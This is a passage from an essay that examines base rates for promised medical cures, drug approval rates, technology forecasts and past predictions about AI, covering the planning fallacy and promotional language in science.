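Farber's comparison with the moon landing suggests a possible reason. Yaqub (2015) revisits the economist Richard Nelson's question of why America could put a man on the moon but not improve life in its ghettos. Nelson and the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz later proposed three rules for recognising problems that technology can fix. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* lists them: the technology must act directly on the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge the result by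 fairly uncontroversial criteria, and research must build on a standard technique that already exists. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, vaccines meet these rules but methods of teaching children to read do not.

For diseases, the rules roughly become three conditions: a single known cause, a clear measure of success and a proven way to intervene. The table shows whether each disease met them when people made the promise or, for hepatitis C, when scientists found the virus. It also includes two eradication campaigns, which are a harder test of the idea.

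| Target | Single known cause | Clear measure | Proven way to intervene | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Eradicated, slightly late |
| Covid-19 vaccine, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Early |
| Hepatitis C cure, 1989 | Yes | Yes | Weak | Cure after about 25 years |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Cancer, 1969 | No | Yes | For a few types | Slow, partial gains |
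| Alzheimer's, 2012 | No | Partly | No | Small benefit |
| Malaria eradication, 1955 | Yes | Yes | Yes | WHO gave up in 1969 |
| Polio eradication, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Missed its 2000 deadline |

The third condition seems to matter most, but it is also the easiest to judge with hindsight, because a method looks proven once it has worked. No mRNA vaccine was on the market before 2020, but there was good evidence in advance that some Covid-19 vaccine would work, because most people recovered from the disease without treatment, whereas people with HIV did not clear the virus.

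Malaria and polio show that meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee success. Mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide DDT, and malaria parasites became resistant to the main drug. Most people with polio have no symptoms, so health workers can't trace it as they traced smallpox. Even when researchers know a disease's cause, that knowledge may not help patients for a long time. Linus Pauling and colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to a faulty molecule in 1949, but the first gene therapies for it didn't reach the American market until December 2023.

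Heart disease has many causes, yet its death rate in the United States has fallen by almost three-quarters since 1950. Doctors could measure blood pressure and cholesterol, lower them with drugs, and count the heart attacks that followed. Much of the fall in cancer deaths also came from reducing a known cause, smoking, that people could do something about. Reducing the causes of a disease one at a time can therefore make it much less deadly, though this is slower than a cure and leaves many people ill.

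Most mental illness meets none of the three conditions fully. General paresis had a single cause, but schizophrenia and depression involve hundreds of genetic variants as well as people's circumstances. Success is hard to measure because doctors rely on symptom ratings, which also improve substantially on placebo. By contrast, *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that people can see plainly whether a vaccine protects them. Existing treatments mostly control symptoms, and nobody knows which part of the illness a curative drug should act on.

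AI would therefore have to do more for mental illness than speed up a method that already works. If depression turned out to have a biomarker that a drug could safely change, as heart disease has cholesterol, AI might not have to find every cause of depression. Psychiatrists have looked for such a biomarker since at least the dexamethasone test of 1981.

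## How often do promising discoveries and technology forecasts come true?

To get a fair base rate, researchers have to choose cases by a fixed rule, regardless of how each one ended, and then count the results, so famous cases can't supply one. Researchers have done such counts for laboratory discoveries, drugs and technology forecasts.

### What became of 101 discoveries

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for discoveries that promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. Lovell-Badge (2013) describes how they chose the articles in *How to distort 0.004% of the statistics*. They screened 25,190 articles and found 562 with words such as "therapy", "prevention", "vaccine"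 or "clinical". They kept the 101 that made a clear promise about patients in the abstract and described something still at an experimental stage. They excluded articles about diagnosis or about how a disease works.

They then checked how far each idea had got by October 2002, about twenty years later.

| Stage reached | Number of the 101 promises |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
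| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 |
| In wide use | 1 |

The one in wide use was a class of drugs for high blood pressure, the ACE inhibitors. The success rate was 27%, 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on how one defines success.

The second line of the table is less impressive than it looks, because a favourable trial can easily be a fluke. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives an example in which researchers test 110 treatments, of which 10 work, in trials so small that they detect a real effect only a fifth of the time. The researchers will find 2 of the 10 treatments that work. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 5 of the 100 that don't work will also pass by chance, so only two of the seven apparent successes are real. The typical randomised trial at the time had just 80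 patients.

Lovell-Badge, a stem-cell biologist writing for a group that defends animal research, thinks the count was too low. Two vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children, were approved after the count ended, and both grew out of research in the sample. Eflornithine, another of the 101, became an important drug for sleeping sickness. Lovell-Badge counts at least seven promises that led to a licensed treatment and at least two that led to a widely used one, which raises the rates to 7% and 2%. Nobody seems to have followed up the 74 ideas that had no trial by 2002, so the true rates could be a little higher still.

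William Crowley, who wrote a commentary on the study, pointed out that the search also missed articles in the same journals on the cloning of growth hormone, which had led to useful drugs. And many discoveries that later helped patients, such as the structure of DNA, came with no medical promise. These are good reasons not to treat the 1% as a measure of what basic research is worth. They matter less for judging promises, since the study counted how often promises that scientists put in writing came true.

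Crowley himself divided the one widely used class of drugs by all of the roughly 25,000 articles and got 0.004%, a much lower figure that opponents of animal experiments still quote. Lovell-Badge rightly objects that nobody had followed up the other articles, so they don't belong in the denominator.

Drug company involvement was the strongest predictor that an idea would reach human trials. Ideas from papers with an industry author got there about eight times as fast, although with so few cases the real factor could be anything from 3 to 19. (Ioannidis later gave the effect as tenfold for industry authors and threefold for industry funding.) Companies may have been good at picking ideas, or they may simply have had the money to test them. Either way, we can infer little from this about which ideas worked. An idea with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely ever to get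 one.

Ioannidis's 2004 commentary, *Materializing research promises*, suggests that the discoveries themselves were often immature, although many scientists blame the poor results on the step from laboratory to clinic. Biologists in the 1980s studied one or a few pathways at a time, but most common diseases turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes. Ioannidis also cites a then-recent claim that all human diseases would be gone by 2050, and calls that target "an utopia".

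Claims do better once they rest on large studies in people, but even famous results are far from certain. Ioannidis (2005) examined 45 clinical studies that reported an effective treatment and had each been cited more than a thousand times. Later research confirmed 20 of them (44%), contradicted 7 and found a weaker effect in another 7. Nobody had properly retested the other 11, so the share that holds up could be higher.

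### From animals to patients

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger count that starts one step later, with treatments already tried in animals. It traces each treatment covered by 122 reviews of how well animal results carry over to people. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Approval typically came ten years after the first animal experiment.

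The 5% approval rate depends a good deal on which diseases the reviewers chose. Treatments for heart and circulatory diseases, including stroke, made up 166 of the 281, and only about 1% of them won approval. About 10% of the other 115 won approval. The rate for cancer was 20%, but that is only 3 of 15 treatments.

None of the 16 treatments for mental illness won approval, but the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. If the true approval rate were 10%, twice the overall average, all 16 would still fail about one time in five.

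Ineichen and colleagues also found that animal and human studies agreed 86% of the time on whether a treatment worked, which is hard to reconcile with so few approvals. This is partly because many of the human studies were small and early, and such studies produce favourable results more easily. A review of stroke treatments that they cite found smaller benefits in early human trials than in animals, and smaller benefits still in the large final trials. Researchers had often tested these treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. Ioannidis noted in 2006 that, of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals, those that researchers chose for human trials had worked no better in animals than the rest.

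A stricter definition of success gives a lower rate. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. One study in five led to a human trial. Of the 83 drugs whose later history the researchers could establish, regulators approved 3 (3.6%) as new treatments for the injury in question. Another 29 had approval for some other condition, and a looser count might have included them. All 83 had reached human trials, so the rate for all treatments that worked in animals must be lower than 3.6%.

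### Drugs that enter human trials

Companies test a drug in three stages before they ask for approval. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, and Phase 2 trials test for early signs of an effect before the large Phase 3 trials. Several firms and universities track how often drugs succeed because investors want to know the odds.

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), one of the most recent large counts, covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug for one disease. Of every 1,000 programmes that began Phase 1, about 473 would pass it, 132 would also pass Phase 2, 73 would pass Phase 3 and 67 (6.7%) would win approval. The approval rate was highest for blood diseases, at 19.1%, and near the lowest for cancer, at 4.7%. Psychiatry was above average, at 8.8%. Chancellor's employer, Citeline, sells the database behind these numbers, but it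 has no obvious reason to make drug development look worse than it is.

Other estimates run from about 5% to 20%, for several reasons. The first is that some count drugs while others count programmes, each of which tests one drug against one disease. If a company tries a drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, that is one success in five programmes but one success from one drug. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted drugs, and found that 18 large companies took 2,092 into trials between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 approvals. Its headline figure of 14.3% is the average of the companies' individual rates, which ran from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. Dividing total approvals by total drugs gives 13.1%.

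The success rate also depends on whose drugs are counted. Large companies buy most of their new drugs from smaller firms, often after early trials have gone well, and the small firms' failures never appear in the large companies' records.

Success rates also depend on when a drug is counted as failed, since companies often drop drugs without announcing it. *Dynamic Clinical Success Rates for Drugs in the 21st Century* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a programme as dead if it has started no new trial for two years, and puts the recent success rate at about 5%. Some of the difference from Chancellor's figure may come from that rule, and some from the many Covid-19 treatments that failed in Phase 3. For 2003 to 2011, the paper reports a rate of 10.0%, almost the same as the 10.4% that an earlier team calculated from a different database, so its method doesn't seem to be biased downwards.

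The success rate has fallen whichever way people count it. Citeline's figure was 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. Chancellor thinks companies have become quicker to drop weak drugs in Phase 1, where the pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%. Success rates in Phases 2 and 3 also declined, though dropping weak drugs earlier should have raised them. Companies may have tackled the easier targets first. The fall may now have stopped, since IQVIA (2026), an industry data supplier, describes success rates as "holding steady". Nearly all the drugs in these counts were designed before AI played much part in the process.

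Sources disagree on how often psychiatric drugs succeed. *Innovation in Drug Development* (2026) reports that over 93% of those entering Phase 1 fail. *Increasing psychopharmacology clinical trial success rates with digital measures and biomarkers* cites a ranking of 21 fields of medicine in which psychiatry came last in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, but Citeline places it in the upper half. Together, the sources suggest that roughly one in eleven to one in fifteen psychiatric drugs entering Phase 1 succeed, and that psychiatry's disappointing record does not come from an unusually low approval rate.

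It comes more from what the approved drugs do. A regulator can approve a drug that beats placebo at an acceptable risk, even if it falls far short of a cure. *Characteristics of Trials Preceding FDA Approval of Novel Psychiatric Drugs* lists the 16 new psychiatric drugs the FDA approved between 2013 and 2024. Eleven of them act on serotonin, dopamine or noradrenaline, much as the first psychiatric drugs did. One, the antidepressant gepirone, won approval in 2023 after nearly 18 years of clinical testing, although only 2 of its 12 effectiveness trials had favourable results.

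These rates are for single drugs, but a promise to defeat a disease can draw on many. If 20 unrelated drugs each had a 7% chance of approval, there would be a 77% chance that at least one would be approved. In practice, drugs for the same disease often rest on the same theory and fail together, as most of the drugs aimed at amyloid in Alzheimer's disease did.

### Forecasts about technology in general

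In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list for his 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications to be correct, but fewer than half in every other field.

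Kahn and Wiener foresaw home computers, automated banking and "two-way pocket phones". But they also expected people to hibernate for months or years, choose their dreams and light up large areas at night with artificial moons. They hoped for more reliable drugs to control mood and personality, much like those Nathan Kline had described to drug manufacturers a decade earlier.

Forecasts called "very likely" should come true about eight or nine times in ten, so Kahn and Wiener were about right on computing and far too confident on everything else. Albright's explanation is that computer parts had been getting cheaper and better at a steady pace and continued to do so, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what people would do with the result. Forecasters had no such trend to extend for hibernation. Amodei's promise involves both kinds of forecast. How capable AI will become is a question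 about computing, where forecasters have done fairly well, but whether patients with schizophrenia will recover belongs with the other fields, where Kahn and Wiener were overconfident.

Later reviews found the same gap, which makes it less likely that the one list by two men was a fluke. Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, collected forecasts from government, industry and academic sources and checked whether each event had happened and how far off the date was. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the researchers could not explain why from their data. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Statistical methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert panels had the largest share of predicted events that happened. The forecasters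 were as likely to be too pessimistic about dates as too optimistic, unlike those in the campaigns against cancer. The researchers had to interpret many of the forecasts before they could score them, especially those in government documents.

Mullins later studied longer-range forecasts, where vagueness is a worse problem. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that nobody could yet say how accurate such forecasts are. Most are too imprecise to score and state no probability, and it is hard to tell which were difficult to get right.

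Military forecasters seem to have done well. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Experts used published information to rate the predictions, and found their accuracy quite high overall. Here too, predictions about gathering and processing information were clearly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new ways to destroy a target. Kott and Perconti worked for the US Army's research establishment, which has an interest in believing that such forecasts are useful. Armies also buy what their planners expect to need, so some of these predictions were partly self-fulfilling.

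In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research searched the works of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for predictions about the real future that could now be checked. Its raters judged 171 correct, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or near misses. That is 44% correct if the 69 are excluded, or 37% if they count as failures. Clarke got 47% of his right, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%.

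In his essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work, disputed a claim he had often heard, that predictions decades ahead are worthless. He thought the results did not support it, at least for Asimov and Clarke. Some of their correct predictions were indeed far from obvious at the time. But a hit rate of 44% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since anyone can reach 90% by making safe predictions, such as that people will still drive cars.

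The software engineer Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He thought the ratings behind Karnofsky's essay were too generous to predictions that were vague or only partly right. Luu scored a different group of well-known futurists and gave most of them very low marks. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, whereas Kurzweil had given himself 86%. They used different lists of predictions, but much of a gap that wide must come from how the predictions were judged. Kurzweil counted a prediction as correct if the technology existed somewhere, while a stricter judge would require that people were using it.

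The rates below measure different things, so they can't be averaged. Some measure how often treatments reached patients, and others measure how often a judge found predictions roughly right. None measures how often people who promised to cure a disease by a certain date did so.

| What was counted | Sample | What counted as success | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory discoveries that promised a treatment (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues) | 101 | Licence within about 20 years | The researchers | 5%; wide use, 1% |
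| Much-cited claims that a treatment works (Ioannidis) | 45 | Later research confirmed the claim | The researcher | 44% |
| Treatments tested in animals (Ineichen and colleagues) | 281 | Approval | Regulators | 5% |
| Drugs for injuries that had reached trials (Entwistle and colleagues) | 83 | Approval as a new treatment for the same injury | Regulators | 3.6% |
| Drug programmes entering Phase 1 (Chancellor) | 10,954 | Approval | Regulators | 6.7%; psychiatry, 8.8% |
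| Drugs of 18 large companies (Schuhmacher and colleagues) | 2,092 | First approval | Regulators | 13–14% |
| Kahn and Wiener on computers and communications (Albright) | Part of a list of 100 | Innovation arrived by 2000 | A panel | About 80% |
| Kahn and Wiener on other fields (Albright) | The rest of the list | Innovation arrived by 2000 | A panel | Below 50% |
| Predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein (Arb Research) | 389 | Prediction correct | Hired raters | 44% |

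## Why do experts promise more than arrives?

Most scientists have seen many projects fail or run late, yet they often expect their own to go to plan. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the *planning fallacy* in *Intuitive Prediction*. They thought it came from taking the inside view, that is, judging a project by its own details without asking how long similar projects took.

Planners tend to leave out delays because each one is unlikely. Suppose a drug programme can go wrong in ten unrelated ways, each with a 10% chance. Its leader can reasonably expect to avoid any one of them, but the chance of avoiding all ten is only 35%.

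Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with almost no past cases to learn from. For such forecasts, they suggested predicting something that very different projects have in common. New products may differ widely, but they all have budgets, so a planner can ask by what percentage such projects usually exceed them. Counting how often people kept their promises about other diseases applies the same idea to cures.

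In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students nearing the end of their theses to predict when they would hand them in. Their best guesses averaged 34 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, and four others had still not finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by the date they had guessed, and fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as possible. Still, students who predicted a later date generally took longer, so an expert's forecasts may likewise help to rank projects even if every date is too early.

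When Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, 71% of their remarks were about their plans for it and only 1% about past problems. In a further experiment, some students had to describe how their usual habits would affect a new assignment. Of these, 60% finished by the time they predicted, compared with 29% of students who weren't asked to do this. Taking this outside view removed their optimistic bias, but their predictions were just as far from the truth on average, because they now erred in both directions.

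Large projects have the same problem. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares final costs with budgets at approval for 11,011 projects, using a database built by the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues. The average overrun was 1% for solar farms, 73% for computer systems, 120% for nuclear power stations and 157% for the Olympic Games. Only about half of all the projects went over budget, so a minority of very large overruns accounts for much of these averages. In an older collection limited to large infrastructure, nine in ten projects went over budget, and planners had not improved in 70 years, according to *Why Mass Media Matter to Planning Research* (2013).

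### The boldest forecast gets heard

The public can end up too optimistic even if experts as a group have no bias. Suppose 20 researchers estimate how long a cure will take, and their answers average 30 years with a standard deviation of 10 years. The most hopeful of the 20 will typically say about 11 years. If a journalist quotes that person, readers will think a cure is about a decade away, even though nobody exaggerated and the average may be right.

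Striking early results disappoint for a similar reason. A treatment can do unusually well in a first trial because it works, because the researchers were lucky, or both, and the luck usually doesn't last into the next trial. Kahneman and Tversky called this regression towards the mean and found that even experts forget to allow for it. It probably helps explain why AbbVie's schizophrenia drug emraclidine failed in larger trials after an excellent first one.

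News editors also select which results to report. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that later reviews failed to confirm about half of the correlations behind causal claims in the media. This would be stronger evidence of selection if someone had shown that the results newspapers ignored held up better.

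Lists of famous failed promises are selective too, and make experts in general look worse than they are. Fye and colleagues collected a broader set of technology forecasts, which were too pessimistic about dates as often as they were too optimistic. Selection may explain a good part of the record of missed cures, although some forecasters in the broader set may also have had less to gain from optimism than the people who promised cures.

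### Rewards that come before the result

People can make money from a promise long before anyone can check whether it came true. Anthropic's prospective shareholders, for instance, had to decide whether to buy shares in November 2026, ten years before the deadline for the cures.

Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, argues that many low estimates for big projects are deliberate. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg debated the point with Kahneman, who had attributed the errors to honest optimism. They eventually agreed that both optimism and deception play a part, and that deception matters more as the stakes rise. A listener often can't tell the two apart, but the difference matters for improving forecasts,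 because reminding planners of past delays may help an honest optimist but won't stop someone who is lying to get a project approved.

Scientists compete for money, jobs and space in journals, and their language has become more promotional. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015), in *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts*, searched four decades of biomedical papers for 25 positive words, such as "novel", "promising" and "unprecedented". The share of papers with at least one of these words in the title or abstract rose from about 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014. The share with any of 25 negative words rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%, and use of neutral words did not increase. Vinkers and colleagues acknowledge that science may have improved enough to justify the praise. That is hard to believe of psychiatry, where antipsychotics worked about as well in trials at the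 end of this period as at the start.

AI researchers have also come to use more sensational language. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts sensational words in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their frequency rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per hundred words between 2015 and 2024, faster than in papers outside machine learning.

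Grant applications with more promotional language seem more likely to succeed. For *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had access to 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, including the rejected ones. Each extra promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of a grant, after allowing for the applicant's record. That is roughly the difference between a 15% and a 20% chance of funding.

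The enthusiastic applicants may have had better ideas. Their proposals combined earlier research in more unusual ways, and the resulting papers appeared in more prominent journals. But Peng and colleagues found no link between unusual proposals and funding, so originality as they measured it can't explain the advantage. Publication in a prominent journal may not be a good test of quality either, because editors may also like confident language. Readers seem to respond to it too. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* that one extra promotional word per hundred in the abstract was associated with 9% to 14% more citations a year for papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*.

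If scientists exaggerate to win money, they should do it most when they are applying for it. Wang and Sun's *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research* (2026) used an AI model to score the language of 400 successful grant applications from China and the United States, and of one paper from each project. AI researchers used more grand language in their applications than cancer immunologists did, and in both fields the papers used much less of it. Some of that drop is natural, because an application has to describe future benefits while a paper reports what happened. The study also leaves out projects that produced no paper, because it used the most-cited paper from each grant.

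University press offices also exaggerate, but they seem to gain little from it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described. Of the releases about research on animals, cells or simulations, 36% made stronger claims about humans than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 86% of news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. But 50% of the exaggerated releases got into the news, compared with 43% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

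Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that journalists were just as likely to cover press releases that included caveats. In the months after the first of these studies came out, 13% of press releases overstated a causal claim, down from 28% in the same months a year earlier. Bratton and colleagues warn that this drop may have been chance, but it suggests that universities could be more careful with little downside.

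### Can a promise help to make itself true?

Some sociologists defend bold promises. Harro van Lente, and later Mads Borup and colleagues, argued that scientists use promises to choose problems, funders use them to justify spending, and companies use them to plan around one another's work. Once enough of them accept a promise, they begin to treat it as a target they have to meet. A promise that is too optimistic at first can therefore help bring about what it predicts.

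Solar power fits this account well. In 2000 Germany guaranteed people who installed solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, partly because it expected mass production to make panels cheap. Manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, which helped make panels cheap, as Germany had expected. Solar panels get about 20% cheaper each time total production doubles, and their cost has fallen by about 90% over the past decade, according to *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*.

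Nuclear power also attracted money and talented people with a grand promise. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Countries built hundreds of reactors, but the cost of a reactor has generally risen with experience. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* blames the way reactors are built. A factory makes millions of identical solar cells and can improve each batch, whereas engineers design much of each reactor for its site. Stricter safety rules also raised costs, so the comparison with solar doesn't show how much of the rise came from construction methods.

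Both promises attracted people and money, but extra effort reliably lowered costs only in solar power. Medical research has both kinds of problem. The Human Genome Project helped make reading DNA thousands of times cheaper, much as mass production made solar panels cheaper. Henry Markram's promise of a simulated human brain helped bring in about €600 million, but nobody knew enough about the brain to build the simulation. A promise can speed up work when researchers already know how to make progress, but for most mental illness they don't yet know how.

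Pursuing a promise that fails also uses up money and people that could have helped elsewhere. Allen Frances criticised Insel's programme at the NIMH for this reason, saying it neglected people who were already ill.

Buehler and colleagues tested whether a prediction by itself changes behaviour. They led some students to predict a later finish, but those students finished no later than the others. Deadlines did have an effect, since students with one week finished in 4.3 days on average and those with two weeks took 9.1. The assignment took about an hour and each student worked alone, so the experiment can't show what happens when a promise attracts other people. It does suggest that a binding commitment has more effect than a forecast.

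### How much does a confident promise tell a listener?

People who make promises to attract money and colleagues have a reason to make them whether or not they will succeed. We can measure how much this weakens a promise as evidence with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

Imagine 1,000 research programmes that each aim to cure a disease within ten years, of which 100 will succeed. Leaders make confident promises in 90% of the programmes that will succeed and 75% of those that will fail, so a confident promise has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 75, or 1.2. Now suppose that some leaders also agree to repay their funders if an independent trial fails by a set date. Half of the leaders who will succeed accept these terms, but only a tenth of those who will fail do, so accepting them has a likelihood ratio of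 5.

| | All programmes | Leader makes a confident promise | Leader also agrees to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will succeed | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Will fail | 900 | 675 | 90 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 12% | 36% |

Hearing the confident promise should raise a listener's estimate of the programme's chance of success by only two percentage points.

These numbers are invented, but real ones can be even less favourable. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 summaries of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that the share with at least one promotional adjective rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Suppose that 97 of every 100 projects use such a word and 20 succeed, all of them among the 97. A project that uses one then has a 20.6% chance of success, compared with 20% for all projects. As Christiaan Vinkers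 told the website Retraction Watch, "If everything is 'robust' and 'novel,' then there is no distinction" (quoted in *Trending Positively*, The Scientist).

A promise is more informative if making it insincerely would be expensive. The repayment terms in the example work because most leaders who expect to fail will refuse them. But a costly commitment shows only that the speaker believes the promise, and the speaker may know little more than anyone else. AbbVie paid $8.7 billion for the company developing emraclidine, and the drug still failed.

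Predictions also tend to be more accurate when the date is near. Students with a one-week deadline missed their predictions by 1.1 days on average, and those with two weeks missed by 2.7. Much of that difference reflects the longer wait, but Fye and colleagues also found short-range technology forecasts more accurate. A speaker who sets a near deadline is also more likely to still be in the job to answer for a failure. Andrew von Eschenbach left the National Cancer Institute in 2006, nine years before the date he had set for ending death from cancer.

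A public test makes a failure harder to explain away if someone other than the person who made the promise judges the result by a rule set in advance. In a Phase 3 trial, for example, a company can publish the outcome it will measure before it treats the first patient. Ray Kurzweil scored his own predictions without such a rule, which allowed his scores to differ widely from Dan Luu's.

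## How accurate have predictions about AI itself been?

Forecasters have generally done better on computers than on other technologies, but their predictions about AI have been wrong by wide margins. For decades after the 1950s, researchers mostly overestimated what AI would be able to do, while in recent years they have often underestimated it, at least in mathematics.

### The first ten-year forecasts

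In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, and the computer scientist Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon (1998) recalled in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* that they made the predictions at a meeting on operations research and published them the following year. They had some evidence. One computer was already designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", according to the text in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020).

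Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics admired. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words.

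IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The predicted theorem came about as late. In 1996 a program, working largely by itself, proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra from the 1930s. A computer had helped to prove in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, but people had designed the argument and used the machine to check the cases. Most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs.

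Simon and Newell had seen computers do easy versions of these tasks, but the hard versions were enormously more difficult. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves. Looking four moves ahead, counting both sides, means considering 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 positions, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight moves ahead means considering more than two trillion. Programmers found shortcuts, but they also needed decades of improvements in computer speed.

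In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, but nobody had such a machine in 1978. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

*How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 published dates for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters had put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. This distance is convenient for a forecaster, who can interest people now and may have retired by the time the date arrives. The paper also reported that experts' dates looked no different from those of amateurs, but the researcher Katja Grace later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The sample shows that many public forecasts were poor, but it doesn't show what a typical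 researcher believed, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date.

### Hospitals and roads

IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Two years later IBM announced that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston would use Watson in a mission "aimed at ending cancer". The hospital spent about $62 million on the project and shelved it before using it in routine care.

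IBM also sold a product called Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual patients. Specialists at a New York hospital had trained it largely on invented cases, so it learned their preferences rather than which patients had lived longest. It agreed with doctors on about 93% of breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bangalore, but on only 49% of colon cancer cases at one in South Korea. In 2018 the news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described some recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. Cancer treatment recommendations are harder to check than quiz answers, because doctors may disagree about the best treatment and may wait years to learn whether they chose well.

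Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than it had in 2016.

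That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a point, because programs match specialists on some narrow tasks, such as spotting certain cancers in mammograms. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals must settle who is liable for a mistake, and cheaper or faster scans can lead doctors to order more.

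Forecasts about self-driving cars failed for similar reasons. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's offshoot Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in April 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020, and when it began a small service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in each car to supervise.

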